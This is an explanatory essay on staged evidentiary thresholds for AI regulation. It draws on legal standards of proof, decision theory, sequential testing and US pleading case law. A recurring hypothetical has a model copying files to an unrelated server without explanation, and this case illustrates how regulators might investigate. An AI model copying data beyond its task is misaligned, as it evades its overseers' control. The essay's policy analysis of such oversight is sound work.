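# Staged evidentiary thresholds for escalating scrutiny of AI systems

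## What staged evidentiary thresholds are

Staged evidentiary thresholds are rules that set how much evidence an authority must have before it takes each step. Weak evidence is enough to open an inquiry, but a penalty requires stronger evidence. Courts and medicines regulators have long worked this way. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to write broadly similar rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

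Suppose an AI company monitors its models and finds logs of one copying files to a server that has nothing to do with its task. The engineers cannot explain it. It may be a fault in the test set-up or an early sign of something dangerous, and nobody has been harmed. Should a regulator be able to ask for the records, test the model, order the company to switch it off, or fine the company on the basis of that log alone?

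Any rule for escalating scrutiny of AI systems has to specify what evidence counts, how convinced the decision-maker must be (the standard of proof), which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive (the burden of proof), and what happens when the evidence is strong enough.

A traffic stop in Kansas shows all four elements on a small scale. Deputy Mark Mehrer checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the state had revoked the owner's driving licence, and pulled the truck over, assuming the owner was driving. He had seen no traffic offence and had not tried to identify the driver. The US Supreme Court upheld the stop in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). The evidence was a database entry that matched the truck, the standard was reasonable suspicion, the state had the burden of justifying the stop, and the consequence was only a brief stop.

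Justice Kagan agreed with the result but cautioned that common sense gives most people no idea how often drivers who lose their licences keep driving. She was persuaded because Kansas almost never revokes a licence except for serious or repeated driving offences. She also treated the database entry as the first step of an inquiry that other facts could end. A regulator looking at strange model behaviour is in a worse position than the deputy, because hardly anyone has the experience to judge how often such behaviour turns out to be dangerous.

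The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as in the example of the copied files. The Open University's *Different levels of proof* sets out the general rule that whoever starts a case has to prove it. If the regulator has the burden, the company can keep running the model without explaining the log entry, whereas if the burden is on the company, that entry could keep the model switched off until somebody explains it.

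Lawmakers can shift the burden of proof with a presumption, a fact that the decision-maker takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes one in the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm to society) if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A developer that disagrees has to argue that its model does not pose that risk.

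### The standards of proof in rising order

Most of the vocabulary comes from Anglo-American law. No approach to evidence is common to all legal systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* points out, so the terms fit an American court better than they fit the European Commission. Their order is still useful for comparing rules.

Reasonable suspicion is the lowest threshold. An officer needs specific facts that point to a particular person, not just a hunch, but the Court in *Glover* repeated that the standard "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy. Police in the United Kingdom need something very similar, "reasonable grounds for suspicion", to stop and search somebody. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that criminal justice would be very different if courts imprisoned people on that basis.

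The next threshold is plausibility, which a civil claim in US federal court must meet at the outset. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court's leading statement of the test, a claim is plausible when the alleged facts would allow a court to reasonably infer that the defendant is liable; a "sheer possibility" of wrongdoing is not enough. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and weighs no evidence. Plausibility therefore measures the quality of an accusation, and its place above reasonable suspicion is only approximate.

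A prima facie case is one with enough evidence to succeed if the other side said nothing. PastPaperHero, a study guide for law students, notes that this is not strictly a standard of proof, since it describes one side's evidence before anyone has tested it. In a staged scheme, an authority can still make a prima facie finding as a provisional conclusion and give the company the chance to rebut it.

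The ordinary civil standard is "more likely than not", which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers the preponderance of the evidence. Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained in *Addington v. Texas* that the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally because society has little stake in who wins a private dispute about money. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings* paraphrases as "substantially more likely than not". American courts use it where someone stands to lose more than money, and Burger's examples include accusations of fraud, deportation and the loss of citizenship. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is the highest. A court that thinks there is a good chance the accused is guilty must still acquit if a reasonable doubt remains.

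Courts mostly refuse to put numbers on these standards, though Ross reports that in some surveys judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at roughly 90% confidence. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court described probable cause, the American standard for an arrest, as "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". In *Iqbal*, it likewise denied that plausibility is a "probability requirement". Burger doubted that anyone knew how jurors understood the three main trial standards, and guessed that they understood the difference between the civil and criminal standards better than they understood the intermediate standard.

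Philosophers disagree about whether these percentages make sense. Legal probabilism uses probability theory to analyse how strong evidence must be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Legal Probabilism"). Its opponents hold that showing something to be very likely is never enough to prove it. Percentages are a poor description of what judges do, but they are a good way for someone designing a rule to check whether a threshold is far too high or far too low.

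### Compute, capability and harm thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: entities that exceed a set value of some quantity get more regulatory scrutiny. An evidentiary threshold has the same form, but the quantity is the strength of the evidence for a particular claim. People who write about AI policy usually mean something else by "threshold", and three other kinds are easy to confuse with this one.

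A compute threshold determines which developers a rule covers. Crossing one, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, does not imply that a developer has done anything wrong. Bommasani and colleagues see clear advantages in using training compute: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the figure. They also think it is a weak guide to risk, because algorithms keep getting more efficient and compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. They conclude that it works best as an easy first filter for identifying developers that may deserve closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler agree and add that compute alone should not generally determine which safeguards a company must ultimately adopt.

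A crude measure is tolerable as a first-stage filter because crossing the threshold mostly brings paperwork and closer attention, and a better measure can follow. The filter will miss some models, so the AI Act also lets a scientific panel issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model below the numerical threshold may pose systemic risk. Thresholds can also use measures other than compute. New York recently replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

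A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, for example whether it can find security flaws in software. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes capabilities as a better proxy for risk than compute, and suggests that crossing a capability threshold should trigger extra safety measures before a company goes ahead with training or release.

A harm threshold specifies how bad an outcome must be, measured, for example, in deaths or money. Koessler and colleagues discuss a related concept, the risk threshold, which combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

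That figure is a probability, which is easy to confuse with a standard of proof, but the size of a risk is independent of the strength of the evidence for it. An aviation regulator could have overwhelming evidence of a small risk, such as a part that fails twice in every billion flight-hours. With frontier AI, the risk is often possibly enormous and the evidence thin. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk so unreliable that they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Legal drafting can also blur the distinction. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a certain kind, which describes the risk without specifying how well anyone has to prove it.

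A single provision can contain several kinds of threshold. According to National Law Review's summary of the version signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety, originally gave developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident". Safety incidents included known cases of critical harm and incidents giving "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, such as certain autonomous behaviour by a model. "Critical harm" is a harm threshold, "increased risk" adds likelihood, and the autonomous behaviour concerns what the model did. "Demonstrable evidence" is an evidentiary threshold. The provision also had a lower evidentiary threshold, because the 72 hours also began once the developer knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

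Lawmakers have since amended the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text uses the term "critical safety incident" but keeps the reasonable-belief trigger, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A company that waits for certainty before reporting will therefore miss the deadline.

### The consequences, and how much evidence each should need

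An authority or a court can take steps against a frontier developer that range roughly from light to heavy. Not every authority can take all of them. The later discussion of inspections covers the European Commission's powers as an example.

| Step | What it involves | What a mistake costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | The developer tells an authority about an event | Some staff time |
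| Request for information | The authority demands documents or answers | Staff time, and secrets in more hands |
| Access to the model | Officials or outside experts test the model | The same, plus a security risk |
| Temporary restriction | The developer pauses or limits the model during the inquiry | Sales and time that it cannot recover |
| Corrective order | The developer must change or withdraw the model | The cost of the redesign, even if the authority later lifts the order |
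| Fine | The developer pays the state | Money that the state can return, and reputation that it cannot |
| Damages | The developer pays the people it harmed | Money, legal costs and reputation |

In a staged scheme, the lighter and more reversible a step is, the less evidence an authority should need before taking it. This implies at least two thresholds. The investigation threshold is the amount of evidence needed to open an inquiry or ask for information. The sanction threshold is the amount needed to impose a penalty, a lasting restriction or damages. One reason to separate them is that a mistaken request for information does little harm. Another is that the early steps produce the evidence for the later ones, so a regulator that had to prove a model dangerous before asking for its logs would seldom be able to prove anything.

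*Addington* is the best legal illustration. Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely, and the Supreme Court had to decide how strong the state's proof must be. It chose a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Chief Justice Burger reasoned that everyone behaves abnormally at some time, so under the lower standard a jury might commit someone because of a few isolated incidents. He rejected the higher standard because psychiatric diagnosis was too uncertain for the state to meet it reliably, and because doctors and relatives would keep watching the patient and could correct a mistaken commitment.

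Much of this also applies to the copied files. An isolated oddity is a poor basis for a heavy measure. A measure under continuing review can rest on less proof than a final one, and a standard that the available science cannot meet would leave the authority powerless. Heim and Koessler similarly accept precautionary safeguards for AI based on compute alone, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. But Burger was protecting a person's liberty, while a developer stands to lose money, time and trade secrets, which is a reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence for restricting a model than for confining a person.

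On this reasoning, the unexplained log should be enough for a regulator to ask what happened and see the relevant records, but not enough on its own to justify a fine.

Even light steps take time and money, so the threshold for investigation cannot be zero. Bommasani and colleagues warn that some reporting systems in other fields have used criteria so broad that they risked making useful reports hard to find. They also cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports in the United States would cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost.

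Damages fit the pattern less well. They are the last step in the table, yet an ordinary civil court awards them on the "more likely than not" standard, which is lower than the one *Addington* set for a commitment that doctors can review and end. This is because wrongly rejecting a claim also harms someone, who goes without compensation for a real injury. The height of each threshold therefore depends on how the burden a false alarm places on the developer compares with the harm done when an authority or court fails to act on a real problem.

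## How the height of each threshold is worked out

Decision theory turns the comparison between false alarms and missed cases into a number. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm (acting where there is no problem) and C_m the cost of a missed case (failing to act where there is one). If the probability of a real problem is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_m. Acting is cheaper when p × C_m is larger than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

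p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Suppose that wrongly restricting a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous model unrestricted does 9. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the expected harm is 0.8 from restricting it and 1.8 from leaving it unrestricted, so the authority should restrict it, even though it will be wrong four times out of five. At 5%, the figures are 0.95 and 0.45, so the authority should leave the model unrestricted. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

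The legal scholar John Kaplan proposed the same rule for juries in 1968. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give it as P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where P is the probability of guilt, Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 90%, roughly where some surveyed judges put "beyond reasonable doubt".

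Each cost is the difference between two outcomes. C_m is how much worse things turn out if the authority leaves a dangerous model alone than if it restricts it. Elkan warns that people easily measure such costs from inconsistent baselines. With AI, the likely mistake is to count all the harm from a possible catastrophe as C_m. If thieves already have a copy of the model, switching off the original prevents only part of the harm, and C_m should include only that part.

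### One thousand alerts

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 alerts a year about odd model behaviour, such as the log of copied files, and 10 of them are real. Staff first screen the alerts by reading a short report on each, and they pass 95% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones. Engineers then open an inquiry into each alert that passed, examining the full records and testing the model. They confirm 90% of the remaining real alerts and, by mistake, 2% of the remaining false ones. The regulator places a lasting restriction on every model with a confirmed alert.

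| Point in the process | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After screening | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| After the inquiry | 8.6 | 2 | 81% |

Screening removes nine out of ten false alerts, but most of the remaining alerts are still false because there were so many false ones to begin with. A regulator that restricted every model at that point would wrongly restrict 99 of them. The inquiry prevents 97 of these wrongful restrictions but misses nearly one more real case. If a wrongful restriction counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 9, the inquiry avoids 97 units and adds 8.6. Leaving aside the cost of the inquiries, they would do more harm than good only if a missed case were more than about 102 times as harmful as a wrongful restriction.

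An 81% probability is far above the 10% threshold for this restriction. If a wrongful fine were nine times as bad as a missed one, however, the threshold for a fine would be 90%, and 81% would not be enough. The same evidence can therefore justify restricting a model without justifying a penalty for its developer.

The ratio between the two kinds of error depends on more than the threshold. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a 91% threshold for conviction can produce any ratio of errors, even more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, because the ratio also depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. Many writers have taken the 91% figure to follow from the English jurist William Blackstone's statement that it is better for ten guilty people to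 escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The ratio of errors in handling alerts also changes with the number of real alerts. With 10 real alerts, the regulator wrongly restricts two models and misses 1.5 real cases. With 100 real alerts out of 1,000 and the same two checks, it would wrongly restrict 1.8 models and miss 14.5 real cases.

### When an inquiry is worth opening

Unless its findings have some other use, an inquiry is worth its cost only if what the engineers find could change what the regulator does next, such as whether it restricts the model.

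Without inquiries, the regulator in the example would leave alone every alert that passed screening, because only about 9% of them are real, just below the 10% threshold. Missing those 9.5 real cases would cost 85.5 units. With inquiries, errors at this stage would cost about 10.5 units, from two wrongful restrictions and just under one missed case. This saves 75 units across 108.5 alerts, or 0.69 units per alert, so the inquiries are worthwhile if each costs less than that.

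The same arithmetic gives an investigation threshold. An inquiry catches 90% of real cases, avoiding a loss of 9 units each, and wrongly restricts 2% of harmless models, at a loss of 1 unit each. For an alert with a probability p below 10% of being real, an inquiry therefore lowers the expected loss from errors by 8.12p − 0.02 units. If conducting the inquiry adds a loss of 0.1 units, it breaks even when p is about 1.5%.

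Above 10%, the regulator would restrict the model even without an inquiry, so an inquiry serves to spare harmless models. It is worthwhile up to a probability of about 47%. Above that, the real cases it would wrongly clear matter more than the harmless models it would spare. With these figures, the regulator should drop an alert below 1.5%, investigate between 1.5% and 47%, and act at once above 47%.

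A new alert has a 1% chance of being real, which is too low to merit a full inquiry. If the alert passes screening, the chance rises to 9%, which is high enough. If an equally informative inquiry cost only 0.01 units, the investigation threshold would fall to about 0.4%, and even an unscreened alert would merit one. These figures support letting a regulator request records on weak evidence, provided that the request costs little and the records are likely to settle whether the alert is real.

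### Wald's test for deciding when to stop

The inquiry in the example ends after a fixed amount of work. In practice, evidence often arrives piece by piece, as when engineers rerun a task to see whether a model copies the files again. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for deciding when to stop collecting evidence.

Wald's test uses the likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) defines it as the probability of seeing the evidence if an act was harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the act was benign. Evidence that appears in 1 in 100 harmful cases and 1 in 1,000 benign ones has a ratio of 10. Evidence that appears in 1 in 5 harmful cases and 4 in 5 benign ones has a ratio of 0.25, which suggests the act was benign.

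Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. In Kaplow's weather forecast example, a 25% chance of snow means odds of 1 to 3, and new data with a ratio of 3 bring the odds to even, or 50%. In the alerts example, passing screening has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, and confirmation by the inquiry has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. Together they multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 427.5, which gives a probability of 81%.

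TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* describes a test in which the investigator makes one observation at a time, multiplies its likelihood ratio into a running product, and stops as soon as the product crosses an upper or a lower bound. (The course uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition.) Let a be the acceptable chance of flagging a harmless case, and b the acceptable chance of clearing a real one. The upper bound is about (1 − b) / a and the lower bound about b / (1 − a). Each is the intended probability of ending at that bound if the problem is real, divided by the intended probability if it is not. Both are approximate because the last observation usually carries the product slightly past the bound.

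With a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the bounds are 95 and about 0.05. Suppose a dangerous model would copy the files in 30% of reruns, and a harmless model in a faulty test set-up would do so in 10%. Each rerun with copying multiplies the total by 3, and each rerun without it multiplies the total by about 0.78. Five reruns in a row with copying would push the total above 95, and twelve in a row without it would push the total below 0.05. If the results are mixed, the engineers keep testing.

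Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) derive bounds on the reduction in sample size, compared with a fixed-size sample, when the evidence accumulates as a Brownian motion, a continuous random path. For the error rates used here, the standard formulas for that setting give an average reduction of about 63% if the case is harmless and 47% if it is real.

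With a base rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 95 gives odds of 95 to 99, a probability of only 49%. If 1,000 alerts went straight to Wald's test, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 real ones and 9.9 of the 990 false ones on average. The regulator would need a ratio of 891 to reach 90% from the same base rate. Wald's bounds depend only on the error rates a and b, so a regulator has to work out acceptable rates from the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error before it starts.

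### Kaplow on deterrence and chilling

The calculations so far take the number of dangerous models as given, but rules also influence what developers do. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, builds this into his analysis of legal proceedings with several stages. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, considers an official who can drop a case now or continue it, paying more and learning more. The official should continue only if:

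Deterrence gain > chilling cost + continuation costs

The deterrence gain is the number of harmful acts prevented by the prospect of continuing such cases, multiplied by the net benefit of preventing each one. Suppose a policy of continuing cases raises the expected legal cost of committing a harmful act from 50 to 60. People to whom the act is worth between 50 and 60 will now refrain. If hardly anyone falls within that range, the policy deters almost nobody, however harmful the act is.

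Chilling is the deterrence of harmless conduct. People give up useful activities because they might look guilty and have to defend themselves. A small rise in expected costs can chill a great deal of activity if many people have only a little to gain from it. *Deterrence in Merger Review*, which models multistage merger control, finds that tougher policies at the two US enforcement agencies can be expected to deter bad mergers, but also a greater number of good ones.

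For AI developers, monitoring is probably one of the harmless activities most at risk. A company that expects every odd log entry to lead to an inquiry has a reason to log less. Less logging would weaken the evidence at every later stage, an effect the simple cost formula leaves out.

Continuation costs cover the work still to come, with each later stage weighted by the chance of reaching it. The defendant's share of these costs also affects deterrence and chilling, because people who expect a costly defence may avoid the conduct even if they expect to win.

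Kaplow also examines the common argument that a weak case should continue when the defendant holds all the evidence. The argument is persuasive if defendants normally hold the evidence for that kind of harm, since dropping all such cases would leave almost no deterrence. It is weaker if the harm usually leaves traces that outsiders can find and this case has none, because the missing traces are a reason for doubt. Developers normally hold much of the evidence about a model's internal behaviour, which favours a low investigation threshold. An attack on another company's servers should leave records there too, so a lack of them would count against the allegation.

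### Whether standards must rise from stage to stage

Kaplow concludes that the standard a case must meet should not necessarily get tougher at each stage, although lawyers commonly assume it should. He also concludes that "tougher" is hard even to define across stages, because the decision-maker has different information at each one.

Kaplow thinks it could be sensible to require stronger evidence to start an expensive trial than to win it, because after the trial there is no investigation left to pay for. Later stages may also call for a lower standard because most weak cases have dropped out by then and the parties have already spent much of the money, which makes continuing cheaper. The best argument for raising the standard as a case proceeds is that the official knows more, so further investigation tends to add less.

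Kaplow also recommends starting with the steps that yield the most information for their cost, especially those likely to yield enough to close a weak case. With the steps in that order, early thresholds should be lower and later ones higher than they otherwise would be. Dividing an investigation into steps can add to its cost, because staff may have to read the same documents or interview the same people twice. In one of his examples, a combined investigation costs 10 and each half costs 6 when done separately, so stopping halfway saves 4 instead of 5.

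None of this rules out the staged scheme for AI. Kaplow compares successive decisions on the way to a single sanction, whereas the steps open to an AI regulator differ in how much harm a mistake would do. His analysis does count against raising the standard merely because a case has been open a long time. It also suggests that an intrusive and expensive inspection might need stronger evidence than a brief restriction that places little burden on the developer.

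The cost formula fits some of those steps better than others. When the aim is to control future conduct, as in licensing, drug approval and merger review, Kaplow finds that the problem largely reduces to the ordinary value of information, so the official continues if the expected benefit of better decisions exceeds the cost. Pauses and restrictions belong mainly in this group. Incentives still matter in these cases. Kaplow notes that the prospect of a ban discourages research into good drugs as well as bad ones, and a pause on a frontier model could affect investment in the same way.

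Fines for past conduct are different because they work mainly by influencing what people do beforehand. Kaplow therefore rejects any fixed target for the probability that a fined defendant did something harmful. The right amount of evidence depends on how much harmful conduct the rule deters and how much harmless conduct it discourages. A 90% threshold for fines is a useful check that a standard is roughly sensible, but it can't be derived from the harm from mistakes in the individual case alone.

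Kaplow acknowledges that most of the quantities in his rule are hard to measure. Allan Erbsen, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2013, called it pathbreaking but objected that its formulas leave out the difficulty of applying broad rules to messy facts. Erbsen also pointed out that it accounts only for deterrence, chilling and the costs of adjudication, and omits values such as procedural justice. A developer's right to see and answer the evidence is one such value, and a regulator should respect it even when a hearing is unlikely to change the result.

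### Where the calculation can go wrong

The jump from 9% to 81% in the alerts example depends on the inquiry using evidence independent of the screening. If the engineers only read the same report and make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 9%. Partial overlap in the evidence is more likely. Suppose the engineers wrongly confirm half of the false alerts that passed screening, instead of 2%. The inquiry would then confirm 8.6 real alerts and 49.5 false ones, so only 15% of the confirmed alerts would be real.

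Elkan describes the same problem in a simple classifier that treats related pieces of evidence as independent. Its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. Elkan's remedy is to find the working threshold by experiment. A regulator could similarly use a rough score to decide which alerts to examine first, but base sanctions on such scores only after comparing past scores with confirmed outcomes. For the inquiry, network records from the receiving server would be better evidence than a second reading of the developer's log.

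Checking repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose screeners check a harmless model every month on fresh data, with a 10% chance of flagging it each time, and open an inquiry the first time it is flagged. The chance of an inquiry within a year is 72%. Wald's test avoids this problem because its running total includes reassuring results as well as suspicious ones. Wald showed that if a case is harmless, the chance that the total ever exceeds 1/a is at most a, however long the testing continues. The guarantee fails if investigators discard clean runs or change what counts as suspicious after seeing the results. It also assumes that they can estimate how likely each result would be under both explanations, and for a new kind of model behaviour those estimates may be little more than guesses.

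Rare catastrophes are harder still, because nobody knows the base rate. Elkan shows how to recalculate a probability for a new base rate if the evidence remains equally common among real cases and equally common among false ones. Applied to the alerts, this gives very different answers:

| Alerts that are real | Share real after screening | Share real after the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 4% |
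| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 81% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 98% |

Experience would narrow the range of plausible base rates slowly. Even if a regulator had fully investigated 1,000 representative alerts and found no real case, the base rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an alert that passed both checks would have a 56% chance of being real, compared with 4% at a base rate of 0.01%. An official who calls such a case "more likely than not" is relying heavily on an assumption about the base rate, and should state that assumption.

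People who disagree about the base rate can sometimes still agree on a restriction. If a missed case does 10,000 times as much harm as a brief restriction, the threshold is about 0.01%, and the probability that a screened alert is real exceeds it as long as at least 1 in 95,000 of all alerts is real. But a large enough figure for C_m would justify restricting almost any model on almost any evidence. That is a good reason to examine the figure closely, count only the harm that the restriction would prevent, and prefer steps that the authority can easily reverse.

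The parties will also dispute the costs. A developer may argue that a wrongful restriction costs 10 units, while the regulator says 1. If a missed case still costs 9, the developer's estimate raises the threshold from 10% to 53%. The disagreement would not affect the decision after the inquiry, since 81% exceeds both thresholds, but for an alert at 30% somebody would have to decide whose estimate to use.

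Lawmakers should settle as much of this as they can before any case arises. After that, the developer has a reason to exaggerate its losses and the regulator has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The US Supreme Court similarly wrote in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a case about ending parental rights, that the standard of proof "necessarily must be calibrated in advance" (quoted in DeKay). A statute need not contain the numbers, but its drafters should be able to say roughly what losses and base rate would make its thresholds reasonable.

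## How civil litigation screens claims in stages

Before 2007, almost anyone who filed a civil claim in US federal court could go on to demand the defendant's documents. That year the Supreme Court raised the threshold for this kind of investigation by requiring claimants to first persuade a judge that their claim is plausible. The later thresholds stayed roughly the same, so researchers could study what happens when a legal system makes the first step harder.

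### One claim from complaint to judgment

Congress had ordered the regional telephone monopolies to share their networks with new competitors. William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus sued the monopolies on behalf of at least 90% of American subscribers to local telephone or high-speed internet services. They alleged that the monopolies had all obstructed the newcomers in similar ways and stayed out of one another's territory, and they inferred a secret agreement. Their claim required an agreement because companies that merely behave alike do not break this part of antitrust law.

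A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a claim before answering it. Under *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), the judge could do so only if it was clear that the claimant could prove "no set of facts" that would justify a win. *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (Souter, 2007) replaced that test with a requirement that the claimant allege enough facts to create a "reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence of illegal agreement". The judge still had to assume that those facts were true, even if they seemed doubtful and a win seemed unlikely.

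Twombly's claim failed because each company had its own reasons to resist competitors and stay out of the other companies' territories. Both sides agreed that it would have been enough to allege, for example, that several competitors made complex and unprecedented pricing changes at the same moment, with no discernible reason other than an agreement.

*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* extended the test to all federal civil cases in 2009. Javaid Iqbal, who was detained after the September 11 attacks, had sued the attorney general and the head of the FBI over his treatment. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) describes the two steps judges have followed since. They first set aside allegations that merely state a conclusion, such as Iqbal's assertion that the attorney general was the "principal architect" of a discriminatory policy. They then use "judicial experience and common sense" to decide whether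 the remaining facts make the claim plausible.

If Twombly's claim had survived, the case would have moved to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The defendants could then have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. At that stage, plaintiffs need evidence and can no longer rely on their allegations. The judge accepts the plaintiffs' evidence and draws reasonable inferences in their favour, but in a conspiracy case, as Souter noted, that evidence must tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. At trial, the plaintiffs would have had to convince a jury that an agreement was more likely than not.

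| Stage | What the judge or jury assumes | What the claimant must show | What passing unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | The alleged facts are true | The facts make the claim plausible | Discovery |
| Summary judgment | The claimant's evidence is true | A reasonable jury could find for the claimant | Trial |
| Trial | Nothing about the disputed facts | The claim is more likely than not | Damages or a lasting order |

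At summary judgment, the stage before trial, the judge must decide whether a jury could reasonably find the claim proved to the standard that will apply at trial. Lawmakers who raise the sanction threshold therefore also make it harder for a claim to reach trial.

### Needing the documents to get the documents

Evidence of any agreement between the telephone companies would probably have been in their files or their executives' memories. Twombly needed discovery to reach that evidence, but could not get discovery without facts suggesting an agreement.

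*Codifying Plausibility Discovery* gives the example of a Black person who wants to sue a city over a policy of tolerating excessive force against Black people. The claimant knows of several suspicious incidents but not when the city adopted the policy or what it covers. Under the old test, it made sense to sue if a lawyer thought discovery would probably fill the gaps. Under the new one, the claim is likely to fail at once, whether or not the allegation is true. The judge rules on the motion to dismiss before the city has to admit or deny the allegation.

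The law professor William Hubbard has argued that the formal threshold hardly matters, because lawyers rarely take cases without good evidence and have their own reasons to put that evidence in the complaint. This is probably true of many ordinary disputes. But Hubbard also points out that the plaintiffs in Twombly and Iqbal sued without such evidence, and that suing on thin evidence can be rational if discovery is likely to produce more.

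Souter argued for the higher threshold mainly because discovery is expensive. He cited a report that it accounts for as much as 90% of litigation costs when the parties use it actively. Twombly's lawyers would have had to search for an agreement between unnamed people at four huge companies at some point in seven years. Souter wrote that the expense would push defendants to settle "even anemic cases" before a judge could examine the evidence, which means the threat of discovery can penalize defendants for claims that nobody has proved.

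In his dissent, Justice Stevens accepted that antitrust litigation could be enormously expensive but thought judges should control the cost by limiting discovery. Discovery could have started with questioning a few executives under oath. One of them, the head of the telephone company Qwest, had reportedly said that moving into a neighbour's market might bring in easy money, "but that doesn't make it right". Justice Breyer similarly suggested in his *Iqbal* dissent that courts could begin with the lower-level defendants, according to FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary*. Souter doubted that limiting discovery would work, because a judge supervising it knows less about the case than either side and cannot tell in advance which requests will be productive.

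Epstein (2008) defended the result in *Twombly* on different grounds. He thought discovery would have added nothing of value to the existing record, and that the decision sensibly balanced the harm of stopping too soon against the harm of going too far. This reasoning is a good basis for ending a particular case, but it does not support a general rule for cases in which the defendant's files could settle the matter.

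*Codifying Plausibility Discovery* proposes that a defendant who calls an allegation implausible should first have to admit it, deny it or state that it does not know. The claimant could then obtain only documents with information that it needs to meet the plausibility test and cannot reasonably get elsewhere. Some judges already allow this, but a search of court decisions found only fourteen that used the term "plausibility discovery", and more than one appeals court has held that *Iqbal* forbids it. The proposal seems better than either a full search or none, since it keeps the first request cheap and limits it to the missing fact.

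### What happened after the threshold rose

The first notable study after *Iqbal* suggested a large effect. Patricia Hatamyar coded more than 1,000 rulings from the legal database Westlaw and found that judges granted 46% of motions to dismiss under the old test and 56% after *Iqbal*, as *Iqbal & The Evolution of Procedural Scholarship* recounts. However, Westlaw probably overrepresents successful motions because judges do not publish all their rulings there.

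Cecil, Cort and colleagues (2011), in *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal*, avoided this problem by using the courts' electronic files. Working for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, they compared 2006 with 2010 in 23 districts that handled 51% of federal civil cases. They left out prisoners and people without lawyers.

| | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
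| Cases with a motion to dismiss in the first 90 days | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Motions granted at least in part | 65.9% | 75.0% |
| Granted, with a chance to amend the complaint | 20.9% | 35.3% |
| Granted, with no chance to amend | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The entire increase in successful motions to dismiss came from rulings that let the claimant amend the complaint. After adjusting for the court, the type of case and earlier amendments, Cecil and colleagues found no increase in dismissals without permission to amend, except in a group of mortgage cases that had multiplied during the housing crisis.

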